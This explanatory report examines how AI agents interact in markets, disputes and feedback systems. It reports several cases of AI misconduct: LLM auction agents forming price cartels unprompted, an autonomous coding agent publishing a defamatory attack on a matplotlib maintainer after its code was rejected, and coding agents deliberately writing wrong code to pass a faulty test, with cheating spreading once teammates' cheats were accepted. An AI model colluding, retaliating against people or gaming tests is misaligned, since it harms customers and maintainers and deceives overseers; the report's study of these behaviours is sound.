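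The market could end the race by collecting offers for a minute and showing them in random order, much as batch auctions do for shares. The expensive restaurant would then sell 50 meals instead of 80, and customers would overpay by $200 in total. The agents would have to get better at comparing offers to eliminate the remaining overpayment.

Businesses may also learn to exploit shopping agents' biases. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers learn to do this separately. For example, the platform might learn which page position an agent favours, while sellers learn which descriptions it prefers. Each strategy makes the other more profitable, and customers pay more even though the platform and sellers never agreed to cooperate.

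Agents that can talk to each other might openly agree on prices. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer could use a chat channel. Without being told to collude, sellers repeatedly used it to form cartels and set minimum prices. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for the same price and promise not to undercut each other. The instructions told each agent to care only about profit, so agents that were also told to obey the law might behave differently.

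Negotiating agents could also make trades possible that are now too small to be worth negotiating. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and owners of copyrighted work. Large publishers can afford lawyers to negotiate such deals, but an individual photographer usually can't. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents negotiate permission, credit and payment for creators. If a lawyer charges $500 to license a $5 photograph, no deal will happen, but an agent that costs ten cents could make one. They expect miscoordination, conflict and collusion in these markets, so they want human institutions to supervise the markets. They don't test whether the agents would bargain well.

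### Hyper-switching

Most people rarely change their bank, insurer or phone company, even when a better offer is available. An agent could check offers every day and move a customer's business as soon as the terms changed, which is known as hyper-switching.

AI shopping agents would hurt firms that rely on customers not paying attention. Suppose a bank holds $1 billion in savings, pays 4 per cent interest and earns 5 per cent by lending the money out, for a profit of $10 million a year. If it cuts its savings rate to 3.5 per cent and only 5 per cent of the money leaves, its profit rises to $14.25 million. If more than a third of the money leaves, its profit falls below $10 million. Savers whose agents are ready to move their money could therefore get a better rate without switching banks.

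Hyper-switching could also break up collusion between sellers. In the earlier example, a shop lost 10 sales for every dollar it charged above its rival's price. Suppose shopping agents raise that to 40 sales. The competitive price then falls from $10 to $2.50. If both shops still charged $15, one that cut its price to $12.50 would take every customer and gain $1,000 in a week, compared with $62.50 before. A week-long price war would cost that shop $1,250, so the threat of one would still be enough to deter the cut, but the threat of a slightly shorter or milder war would not.

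But the same quick reaction could destroy a healthy bank. Suppose the bank also has $50 million of its own money, and holds $950 million in long-term loans and $100 million in cash. A rival raises its rate slightly, and agents move $600 million to it within an hour. The bank has to raise $500 million by selling loans quickly. If buyers pay 90 cents on the dollar, it loses about $56 million, more than all of its own money, and it fails. If the same savers had left over two years, the bank could have waited for borrowers to repay.

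Agents that accounted for this would have a reason to withdraw money before the others did, even if the interest rate was acceptable. A rumour could then start a run. Deposit insurance removes much of this incentive, but it wouldn't stop agents from moving money to get a better rate.

Hyper-switching can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on how departures affect the customers who stay. If a bakery loses customers, it has a reason to cut its prices, which benefits those who remain and may bring others back. If a bank loses deposits too quickly, the remaining savers are in more danger. A similar problem can develop more slowly in health insurance. If agents move healthy people to cheaper policies, those left behind cost more to insure on average, so premiums rise and more healthy people leave.

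The danger is greatest when many agents act at once. If a million agents run on the same model and all move savings for a gain of 0.1 percentage points, a rate change that small could empty a bank. If some wait for 0.1 points and others for 0.5, or if each waits a random number of days, the bank has time to adjust. Notice periods would also help, but long ones would bring back the customer inertia that lets firms offer poor terms.

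### Who gains from a better agent?

A selling agent that quickly undercuts others seems to earn more than one that leads prices upward. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini usually opened with the highest price and kept market prices high, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A seller could therefore pay for an agent that raises rivals' profits more than the seller's own.

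A more capable model may end up in this costly role. When Keppo and colleagues paired a large model with a smaller one, the large model set the high price and the small one followed. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, however, language models profited from adapting faster than ordinary learning programs. Most of that advantage disappeared when the ordinary program could work out what every possible price would have earned, so better information can make up for a less sophisticated program.

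The prices customers pay depend largely on how many of them have agents. Brookings notes that shopping tools can put pressure on prices only if many people care enough to use them. Suppose half the customers in the earlier example use agents. If both shops must charge everyone the same price, the price settles at $4. People without agents save $6 without doing anything, while those with agents pay $1.50 more than they would if everyone had one. But if the shops can tell which customers use agents, they can charge those customers $2.50 and everyone else $10.

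## How does a program become a party to a dispute, and do disputes then multiply?

Agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people will also argue for them over late deliveries, unpaid bills and refused refunds. A program cannot sue or be sued in its own name, but it can pick an opponent, make demands and keep pressing them, which is most of what a party to a dispute does. Programs also make it easier for people to start disputes of their own.

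### Tool, delegate or neither

Suppose a landlord won't return a tenant's $900 deposit. The tenant might ask a chatbot to draft a letter, then read it and send it herself. The chatbot is a tool, and she still decides whether there will be a dispute. Or she might give an AI agent access to her email and tell it to recover the deposit and accept anything above $700. The agent is then a delegate, which makes and answers claims on her behalf. It could send the first demand, reject an offer of $500 and settle for $750 before she has read any messages.

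A program can also get into a dispute nobody asked for while pursuing a goal its user gave it. Suppose the tenant only asked her agent to find her a new flat. The agent works out that she can't afford one without the deposit, and it decides on its own to threaten the landlord with bad reviews unless he pays.

A program used as a tool needs very little, because its user supplies the purpose and takes the action, such as sending a letter. A program acting as a delegate needs a goal it can apply to new situations, some means to act (such as an email account or permission to spend money), and enough persistence to follow up a week later. A contest that nobody ordered requires the same three things and a principal who isn't watching, so anyone who sets up a delegate has already supplied most of the conditions for one.

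Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists have mostly studied AI as a tool and should now study agents as actors too. He draws on an existing distinction between crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. One example of a crime by AI is a program that bought illegal goods online. He also separates behaviour that breaks a norm from behaviour that breaks a law, and unlawful behaviour from crime, so an agent can do a lot of harm without committing a crime.

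AI agents acting for people could settle more disputes or start more of them. Jurcys and Fenwick hope that agents will negotiate copyright licences, but they also cite a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by late March 2026. An agent that searched for every use of a photographer's pictures would find many she would never have noticed, and each could lead to a licence or a demand for damages.

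### The bots that undid each other's edits

Volunteers have long used bots, simple programs that run by themselves, to fix links and remove vandalism on Wikipedia. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted how often these bots reverted each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. A revert restores an earlier version of an article, cancelling another editor's change.

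On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times in those ten years, while the average for people was three. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. The researchers blamed a lack of coordination, since individual volunteers created the bots and had no formal way to check them against other bots.

Measured by reverts, bots had more disputes per year than people, mostly because they made far more edits. A smaller share of bots' edits were reverts. Bots on the Portuguese Wikipedia reverted each other 185 times on average, compared with 24 times on the German one, but that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much the bots edited.

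Disputes between bots were also slow, typically with about a month between one revert and the next, whereas people often responded within two minutes or a day. The bots worked through articles systematically and might not return to one for weeks, and Wikipedia's rules usually made them wait ten seconds between edits. People could watch a few favourite articles and react at once.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most of these reverts weren't fights. One example is a page that forwarded readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009, a human editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page within five hours. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed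 the forwarding page back. This restored the earlier version exactly, so it counts as a revert. But both bots ran the same published code, and either would have made the other's edit.

Geiger and Halfaker sorted about 560,000 reverts between bots, from seven language editions over 15 years. Almost 96 per cent were updates to links like this one. In 94 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other in return on that article. They estimate that at most 4 per cent of the reverts, and probably about 0.5 per cent, came from bots with opposed instructions.

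The largest apparent attack was a planned clean-up in March 2013, when Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. A new central database had made many links between language editions redundant, and Wikipedia's volunteers had approved Addbot to delete them. Tsvetkova and colleagues agree that the new database probably ended the pattern they had found, because the link-fixing bots had produced most of it.

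A few conflicts were real. FrescoBot shortened links that Mathbot had written, and Mathbot restored the longer form at its next daily update. The two made 41 such reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept putting them back, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on a single page.

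Even these cases were closer to poor coordination than to conflict, because the bots' owners wanted the same thing and fixed the problem once they heard about it. The dispute that took the most effort was among people, when dozens of volunteers argued for two months, in 17,500 words, about which links Mathbot should be allowed to make.

Geiger and Halfaker classified most reverts by the notes that bots leave to describe their edits, and these notes can be wrong. CyberBot II, for example, described its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting them. The researchers checked random samples of the actual edits to catch such errors. Both had been active Wikipedians for over a decade and had worked for the foundation that runs the site. This experience helped them understand the records, though it may have made them more willing to defend the community's rules.

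The site's rules for bots may explain why real conflicts stayed rare and small. A bot needs approval for a specific task, its owner has to answer complaints, and any administrator can block it.

### A coding agent attacks a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent with none of these restrictions got into a dispute with Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to a blog post by Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for a task marked as suitable for beginners, and Shambaugh rejected it. The project had been struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code, and jmason.ie (2026) quotes his explanation that all new code needed a human who could show they understood it.

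The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the post as a 1,100-word attack meant to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, set its own reminders to check for replies, and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

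The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but this is in a list of denials and is probably missing a "not". After the agent reported that people were criticising its post, the operator told it to "act more professional" and gave no other instruction.

A file describing the agent's personality called for persistence, with lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary", and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It also included an instruction not to be an "asshole", and no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared. They might be the operator's words, the agent's or a mixture.

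The operator had therefore given the program a goal (getting code accepted), the means to act (accounts on a coding site and a public blog) and reminders that kept it going. Shambaugh became its opponent when he rejected the code.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The agent worked for 59 hours without a long break, and it researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have, which supports the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, and nobody outside has seen the messages between the operator and the agent. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack, which is unexpected if the attack was an accident that horrified them.

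One case can't show how often such attacks will happen, but it does show how little effort they now take. The agent needed only a rejected contribution to start one, while Shambaugh had to spend his own time investigating and answering it.

### Who answers for a program?

Since no program is a legal person, courts look for a person or company behind it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who builds or uses AI from claiming in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

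Responsibility is easiest to assign when a program is used as a tool. A person who files a lawsuit full of invented cases is responsible for it even if a chatbot wrote it. A program that acts as a delegate also usually binds the person it acts for. American law allows two programs to make a contract even if no person reviews its terms, so a tenant whose agent accepts a $750 settlement may be bound by it. She might not be bound if the landlord knew that the agent had no authority to settle.

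Contests that nobody ordered are harder, because many legal claims depend on what someone knew or should have foreseen. A person suing over a false and damaging blog post usually has to show that whoever published it was at least careless. An agent can't be careless in the legal sense, so the case would depend on whether its operator had good reason to expect an attack from an agent with a public blog, a combative personality and orders to act without asking. Publicity about the Shambaugh case makes it harder for the next operator to deny having had good reason to expect one.

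A court also has to find the operator. The agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. Campedelli asks who should count as the perpetrator of such acts but doesn't settle the question. Until someone does, an operator who expects to stay anonymous has little financial reason to supervise an agent closely.

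### When claiming gets cheaper

Far more disputes involve AI as a tool than as an attacker. People make a claim if they expect to gain from it, that is, if

chance of winning × value of the claim > cost of claiming

Suppose 1,000 people have grievances spread evenly in value between $0 and $1,000, and each expects a 30 per cent chance of winning. If a claim costs $150, it is worth making only for grievances above $500, so 500 people claim. If AI cuts the cost to $15, the threshold falls to $50 and 950 people claim. The table shows variations.

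| Case | Cost of claiming | Chance the claimant expects | Lowest grievance worth claiming | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $150 | 30% | $500 | 500 |
| Cheap drafting | $15 | 30% | $50 | 950 |
| Almost free drafting | $1.50 | 30% | $5 | 995 |
| Drafting falls from $50 to $5, fee stays at $100 | $105 | 30% | $350 | 650 |
| No cheaper, but AI flatters the claimant | $150 | 60% | $250 | 750 |
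| Cheap drafting and a pessimistic forecast | $15 | 4% | $375 | 625 |

The first tenfold cut in cost almost doubles the number of claims, but the next adds only 45, because nearly everyone with a grievance has already claimed. Faster and cheaper drafting can't raise the number much further unless people also discover grievances they didn't know they had. Chatbots might help them do that, since people can ask one whether a letter from their bank breaks any rules.

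Court fees limit the effect too. A federal lawsuit in the United States costs $405 to file, however quickly the plaintiff writes it.

The expected chance of winning matters as much as the cost, and people often misjudge it. The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which Americans who sued in federal court without a lawyer lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017. Some people settle before a judgment, so a claimant's chance of getting something is higher than 4 per cent. But Law Gazette's *The low down* reports that chatbots, which tend to favour the person asking and are given only one side, lead some British claimants to overestimate their cases. If people file as though they had a 30 per cent chance when it is really 4 per cent, 325 of the 950 cheap claims will lose money on average, even at $15 each.

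More claims don't necessarily mean more damage. Suppose each claim also costs the other side $200 to answer. Without AI, 500 claims cost both sides a total of $175,000. If only the claimants use AI to draft, 950 claims cost $204,250. If the other side also uses AI and its cost per answer drops to $20, the total falls to $33,250, although there may be the added cost of paying a judge to read the claims.

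### AI-written lawsuits

American federal courts provide the best evidence that AI has led to more claims. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. The share in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed near 11 per cent for about two decades, then rose to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year.

| Cases with a self-represented party | Before capable AI | Latest figure |
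|---|---|---|
| New cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Court filings, orders and other entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Dismissed by a judge* | 60% | 63% |
| Settled* | 20% | 23% |
| Lost* | 19% | 13% |

*Share of cases that ended within 180 days. The latest figures are averages for the whole period since capable AI arrived.

Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to start a case, rather than from defendants. It was concentrated in types of case where writing a clear complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights claims, and barely appeared in complex fields such as patents. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides didn't fall, so most of the new plaintiffs probably wouldn't otherwise have hired a lawyer.

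Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers and probably had too few by people without lawyers, so the share among self-represented plaintiffs may be higher.

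This evidence is strong but indirect. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without access to compare against, and Shah and Levy don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase. A local cause is unlikely, since all but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before 2023.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise and looked for signs of AI in the complaints of self-represented plaintiffs, such as sentences of very even length and words that chatbots overuse. Complaints with these signs contained more legal citations than the others, but judges dismissed 61 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. Plaintiffs rarely won, and those whose complaints showed these signs won no more often. Many recent cases are still open, so these figures could change.

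About 79 per cent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared before in the sample, compared with 70 per cent of the other complaints. This is evidence against a few habitual litigants being behind most of the AI-flagged complaints. AI could increase the number of people who win by helping more people get to court, even if it doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning once there.

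In the filing model, cheaper filing brings in extra claims that are worth less money but are just as likely to succeed. Both studies fit this model, since overall outcomes for self-represented plaintiffs have hardly changed. Neither study measured whether the new claims were smaller.

### Tribunals and complaints bodies

The evidence from outside the federal courts is less complete. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 per cent in a year. The office thinks complaints rose partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help. Inquiries rose by only 19 per cent, so many of the extra complaints probably didn't lead to an inquiry.

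Claims to British employment tribunals were also 54 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Mondaq's *Employment Tribunal claims are rising rapidly*. According to the minutes of a meeting of the tribunals' users, AI makes claims and responses by people without lawyers too complex. But the minutes also record a rise in whistleblowing and discrimination claims.

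Long queues can make the rise in claims look larger than it is. BCLP's *Record backlog at the Employment Tribunal in England and Wales* (2026) reports that open cases grew from 45,751 to 68,192 in the year to January 2026, while the number of cases closed fell by almost a fifth. If the tribunals had closed as many cases as the year before, the backlog would have grown by about 15,800 instead of 22,400. Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026) cites research that also found that an unprecedented surge in claims did not cause the backlog.

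Australia's financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than a year earlier. It told Capital Brief (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*) that AI-written complaints sometimes include irrelevant material or legal arguments that don't apply in Australia, which can slow a case down. But the authority's head also blames households' financial stress for the rise (Insurance News, *Cost-of-living crisis drives rise in ombudsman caseload*), so AI may be helping people complain without being the reason they want to.

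People in Britain can use the same chatbots, yet complaints to financial firms there rose by only 0.9 per cent between the first and second halves of 2025, to 1.87 million, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m* (2026). Complaints about insurance rose by 10 per cent, while those about banking fell.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* says that the number of cases at the next stage of appeal was falling back to earlier levels in 2025/26, and attributes this to measures that led to better-evidenced complaints. Since April 2025, the service has charged law firms and claims companies up to £250 for each case beyond their first ten in a year. The share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35 to 18 per cent. The filing model predicts fewer weak claims after such a fee,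 though other measures may also have helped.

Disputes over health insurance have far more room to grow. On HealthCare.gov, the American government's insurance marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023 but won more than four in ten of those appeals, according to the health research group KFF. Given that success rate, the effort of appealing, or not knowing how, probably stops many people. AI could remove both obstacles. Even if appeals rose tenfold, more than nine in ten denials would still go unchallenged.

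### When both sides use AI

The other side can use AI to reply. Shah and Levy found that court filings and other entries also increased in cases where the parties had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case in the first 180 days. They warn of an arms race in which each side writes more because the other does. Congress sets the number of federal judges, so an agency or court that has to read everything could fall behind even if nobody's chance of winning changed.

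AI can also make settlement harder by lowering the cost of arguing a case. East and West could find a deal over their territory because both wanted to avoid the losses of a war, and the cost of a trial gives the two sides in a lawsuit a similar reason to settle. Suppose a claim is worth $1,000. The claimant thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of winning, while the defendant thinks she has 20 per cent. If a trial costs each of them $150, she will accept anything above $250 and the defendant will pay up to $350, so they can settle. If AI cuts each side's cost to $15, she wants at least $385 and the defendant will pay no more than $215, so they go to court.

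In general, the two sides can't settle when

difference in expected chances × value of the claim > both sides' costs added together

AI can also reduce the difference in expectations. If both sides consulted a reliable model and then expected 31 and 29 per cent, they could settle for about $300 even with costs of $15 each. AI's effect on the number of trials therefore depends on whether it improves forecasts faster than it makes arguing cheaper. A chatbot that flatters each side pushes their expectations further apart. So far, the share of quickly resolved self-represented cases that end in settlement has risen slightly, so there is no sign that cheaper arguing is preventing settlements.

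### Settling without a judge

Software can also settle disputes. On the shopping site eBay, a buyer whose parcel hasn't arrived chooses a complaint from a list. The software prompts the seller for tracking details and suggests remedies such as a refund. If the two can't agree, eBay decides under its standard rules. Colin Rule, who used to run the system, has said it handled about 60 million disputes a year and that software resolved around nine in ten without staff.

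That is about 200 times the number of civil lawsuits that people file in American federal courts each year. The number of formal disputes is high because each one costs so little, and it doesn't show that eBay is unusually hostile. Hardly anyone would go to court over a $30 lamp, so without such a system most of these buyers would probably just have lost their money.

The method works well for disputes that depend on a few simple facts, such as whether a courier delivered a parcel. eBay also has power over both parties, since it can take a refund from a seller or close an account. But a claim of discrimination at work may depend on years of conversations that the parties remember differently, and a chatbot company can't make an employer pay.

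When only the amount is in dispute, each side can give a program its limit in secret. If the claimant will accept $400 and the insurer will pay $500, the program settles the claim at $450. If the limits don't overlap, neither side learns the other's. But each side has a reason to exaggerate. A claimant who would accept $400 may enter $550 in the hope of getting more, and then there is no deal. Running the program faster doesn't prevent this, because neither side can see what the other would really accept.

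Automatic settlement can also attract false claims. Suppose answering a complaint properly costs a firm $30, so it saves money by paying $20 to everyone who complains. If AI can write a complaint for $15, people with no grievance can make $5 each time, and the number of complaints has no natural limit. The firm can stop this by checking one in three complaints at random and rejecting the false ones. A false complaint then brings in $13.33 on average, less than the $15 it costs to write.

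## When does a population of AI agents become unstable?

Unlike a dispute, instability can arise among AI agents that all want the same thing. When many agents notice the same problem and each tries to fix it, their combined response may be strong enough to cause the opposite problem. Whether these swings die out or grow depends on how strongly the agents react, how many there are and how old their information is.

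### Five agents and one warehouse

Suppose five purchasing agents supply a warehouse that is 1,000 crates short. In each round, every agent orders 30 per cent of the shortage it sees, or returns 30 per cent of any surplus, without accounting for what the other four do. Together they correct 150 per cent of the error. If their stock figures are up to date, the shortage of 1,000 becomes a surplus of 500 and then a shortage of 250. The error soon shrinks to almost nothing.

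Now suppose the figures are one round old. The agents order 1,500 crates, then order another 1,500 because their figures still show the original shortage. By the time they first see a surplus, the actual surplus has reached 2,000 crates.

| Round | Up-to-date figures | Figures one round old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 short | 1,000 short |
| 1 | 500 over | 1,000 short |
| 2 | 250 short | 500 over |
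| 3 | 125 over | 2,000 over |
| 4 | 63 short | 1,250 over |
| 5 | 31 over | 1,750 short |
| 6 | 16 short | 3,625 short |

In general, if the information is *d* rounds old, the error dies out only if the agents' total correction per round stays below

2 × sin(π ÷ (4*d* + 2))

The mathematical paper *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) gives the same limit in an equivalent form. The table shows how quickly the limit falls.

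| Age of information | Limit on total correction per round | Agents who can each correct 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 200% | 6 |
| 1 round | 100% | 3 |
| 2 rounds | 62% | 2 |
| 5 rounds | 28% | 0 |
| 10 rounds | 15% | 0 |

The five agents could solve their problem by each ordering a fifth as much. Their total correction would then be 30 per cent, and the error would eventually disappear even with figures four rounds old. However, they would correct a shortage more slowly when the figures are fresh, with 70 per cent of it remaining after one round.

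### Seeing sooner and acting more often

Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic feedback shift" for what happens when a controller becomes fast enough to keep a system stable. One of Sandberg's examples is a boat that sways from side to side because the person steering reacts too slowly. The warehouse agents go through the same shift if their figures arrive one round sooner, because this doubles the limit on their total correction from 100 to 200 per cent.

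Acting more often can make the population unstable. Suppose the stock figures are always an hour old, and each time the five agents act, they each correct 15 per cent of the error, or 75 per cent in total. If they act once an hour, the figures are one round old and the error dies out. If they act every six minutes, the figures are ten rounds old. The error then grows, because the total correction per round is above the limit for stability, which has fallen to 15 per cent.

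The agents could still act every six minutes if they made each correction a tenth as large. *On Robustness Analysis of a Dynamic Average Consensus Algorithm to Communication Delay* (Moradian and Kia, 2018) gives the limit for agents in a network that adjust continuously. In the simplest case, the total rate of correction multiplied by the delay must stay below π/2, or about 1.57. Agents can therefore act as often as they like, as long as they don't try to correct more than about 157 per cent of an error in the time it takes news of that error to reach them.

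If information arrives faster and agents act more often in the same proportion, the system's stability doesn't change, but people have less time to intervene. When the original five agents act on figures one round old, their error grows by about 22 per cent a round on average and becomes a thousand times larger in 34 rounds. That gives the warehouse manager about a month to step in if a round lasts a day, or about half a minute if it lasts a second.

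Stability also depends on how the agents are connected. Moradian and Kia show that the delay a network can tolerate falls as its best-connected agent gains neighbours. *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) likewise reports that networks with hubs cope badly with long delays, though agents can tolerate any delay if their corrections are weak enough. Weak corrections also slow the agents down. *Consensus in Multi-Agent Systems with Uniform and Nonuniform Communication Delays* (2026) describes this trade-off for agents trying to agree on a value, and shows that calculating the limit more precisely lets them take larger steps than an older rule of thumb allowed.

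### Drivers who learn too fast

These agents follow a fixed rule, but agents that learn from experience can overshoot too. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a large number of drivers who choose between two roads every day. Each road gets slower as more people use it. After each trip, the drivers become less likely to take the road that was slower that day, and a learning rate sets how much less likely. If a share *x* of drivers takes the first road today, the share tomorrow is

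*x* ÷ (*x* + (1 − *x*) × e^(*a*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the share at which both roads are equally slow, and *a* is roughly the number of drivers multiplied by the learning rate.

Suppose the roads are identical, so *b* is one half, and the learning rate is 0.004. With 1,000 drivers, *a* is about 4. If 60 per cent of them take the first road today, 50.1 per cent will take it tomorrow, and the traffic stays balanced from then on. With 5,000 drivers, *a* is about 20. The share goes from 60 per cent to 17, then 99, then 1, and the drivers end up crowding onto one road one day and the other the next. The learning rate is the same in both cases, but congestion differs more between the roads when there are more drivers, so drivers react more strongly.

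The traffic settles only if *a* × *b* × (1 − *b*) is less than 2. Near the balanced split, this product is the fraction of any imbalance that the drivers together correct in a day, so the limit is the same 200 per cent as for the warehouse agents with up-to-date figures. With two identical roads and this learning rate, the traffic settles only if there are fewer than about 2,000 drivers.

Above the limit, averages become misleading. In the example with 5,000 drivers, the average trip takes almost twice as long as it needs to. Yet over many days exactly half of all trips use each road, so a traffic engineer who looked only at monthly totals would think the roads were balanced.

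If one road is better than the other, traffic can become chaotic. With *b* at 0.7, raising the number of drivers produces a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and eventually traffic that never settles into a pattern. A tiny difference on the first day can then lead to very different traffic later. Chotibut and colleagues prove that this happens for any pair of unequal roads once there are enough drivers, however small the fixed learning rate. Letting the rate shrink over time doesn't help if the number of drivers keeps growing to match.

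Drivers who updated their choices every hour instead of every day would go through the same cycle 24 times as fast. The limit would still be about 2,000 drivers, because it depends on how much they change their minds at each step.

The proof covers one family of learning rules, and today's AI agents don't follow those rules exactly. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in leading AI systems. They also cited research in which chaos becomes the norm among simpler learning programs as the number of agents increases.

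### Too little capacity

The physicist Neil Johnson, who also led the study of ultrafast stock-market crashes, experimented with real language models in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). Seven agents competed for a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time, as seven electric cars might compete for a few charging points. The agents ran on small, old models that could fit on a phone or in a car.

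In each round, an agent saw how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and its model predicted the next number. The agent then decided whether to try or hold back, without knowing the resource's capacity or how many other agents existed. If too many tried, the system was overloaded, and agents that had held back scored a point while the others lost one. If there was enough capacity, the agents that had tried scored.

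Johnson varied four factors:

- whether the agents used different models or the same one
- whether they learned from their results
- whether they formed groups of agents with similar habits, which he calls tribes
- how scarce the resource was

He did not vary speed. Every agent made one decision per round, and the results would be the same whether a round lasted a microsecond or a week.

When the system had room for fewer than about half of the seven agents, the simplest agents overloaded it least often. They tried to use it at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Learning agents that all had the same model overloaded it most often, because all seven could make the same choice at once. Learning agents with different models did better, but still overloaded it much more often than the random agents.

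When there was room for more than about half the agents, the order reversed, and varied agents that learned caused almost no overloads. This reversal happened at about the same ratio of capacity to agents with 7, 11 and 15 agents. A city with seven cars and two charging points would therefore do best with the simple agents, but with five charging points it would do better with varied agents that learn.

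Tribes helped only when the resource was scarce. The seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent in neither, so no more than three moved together. With 15 agents and room for six, tribes reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points. With room for ten, they increased overloads by about 9 points, because the groups were too small to use all the capacity and because demand varied more than necessary.

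The comparison gives the simple agents an advantage, which weakens the suggestion in the paper's title that intelligence made things worse. Johnson set the simple agents' probability of trying to use the resource from its true capacity, which the other agents never learned. Even so, the simple agents overload a resource with room for two of the seven agents about 32 per cent of the time, and one with room for five about 36 per cent of the time, because their average demand equals the capacity and random variation often pushes it higher. They compare well under scarcity mainly because the other agents do so poorly.

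Some agents did well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, the system was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet agents in tribes that followed their model's prediction won 84.2 per cent of the time. They must have won mostly by holding back during an overload rather than by using the resource.

Larger models may not solve the problem. Johnson reports that when Mori and colleagues repeated the experiment with three large commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4-turbo, the more capable ones did worse. Much stronger models have come out since.

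If agents like these decided a thousand times as fast, they would cause a thousand times as many overloads a day, but no more per decision. A hospital whose devices share a wireless channel would care about both figures and about how long each overload lasted, because a ten-minute delay could matter to a patient even if a one-millisecond delay might not.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also amplify each other's bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among AI agents that write code. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

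Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke its instructions by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, which in most experiments showed whether each piece had been accepted or rejected.

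| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

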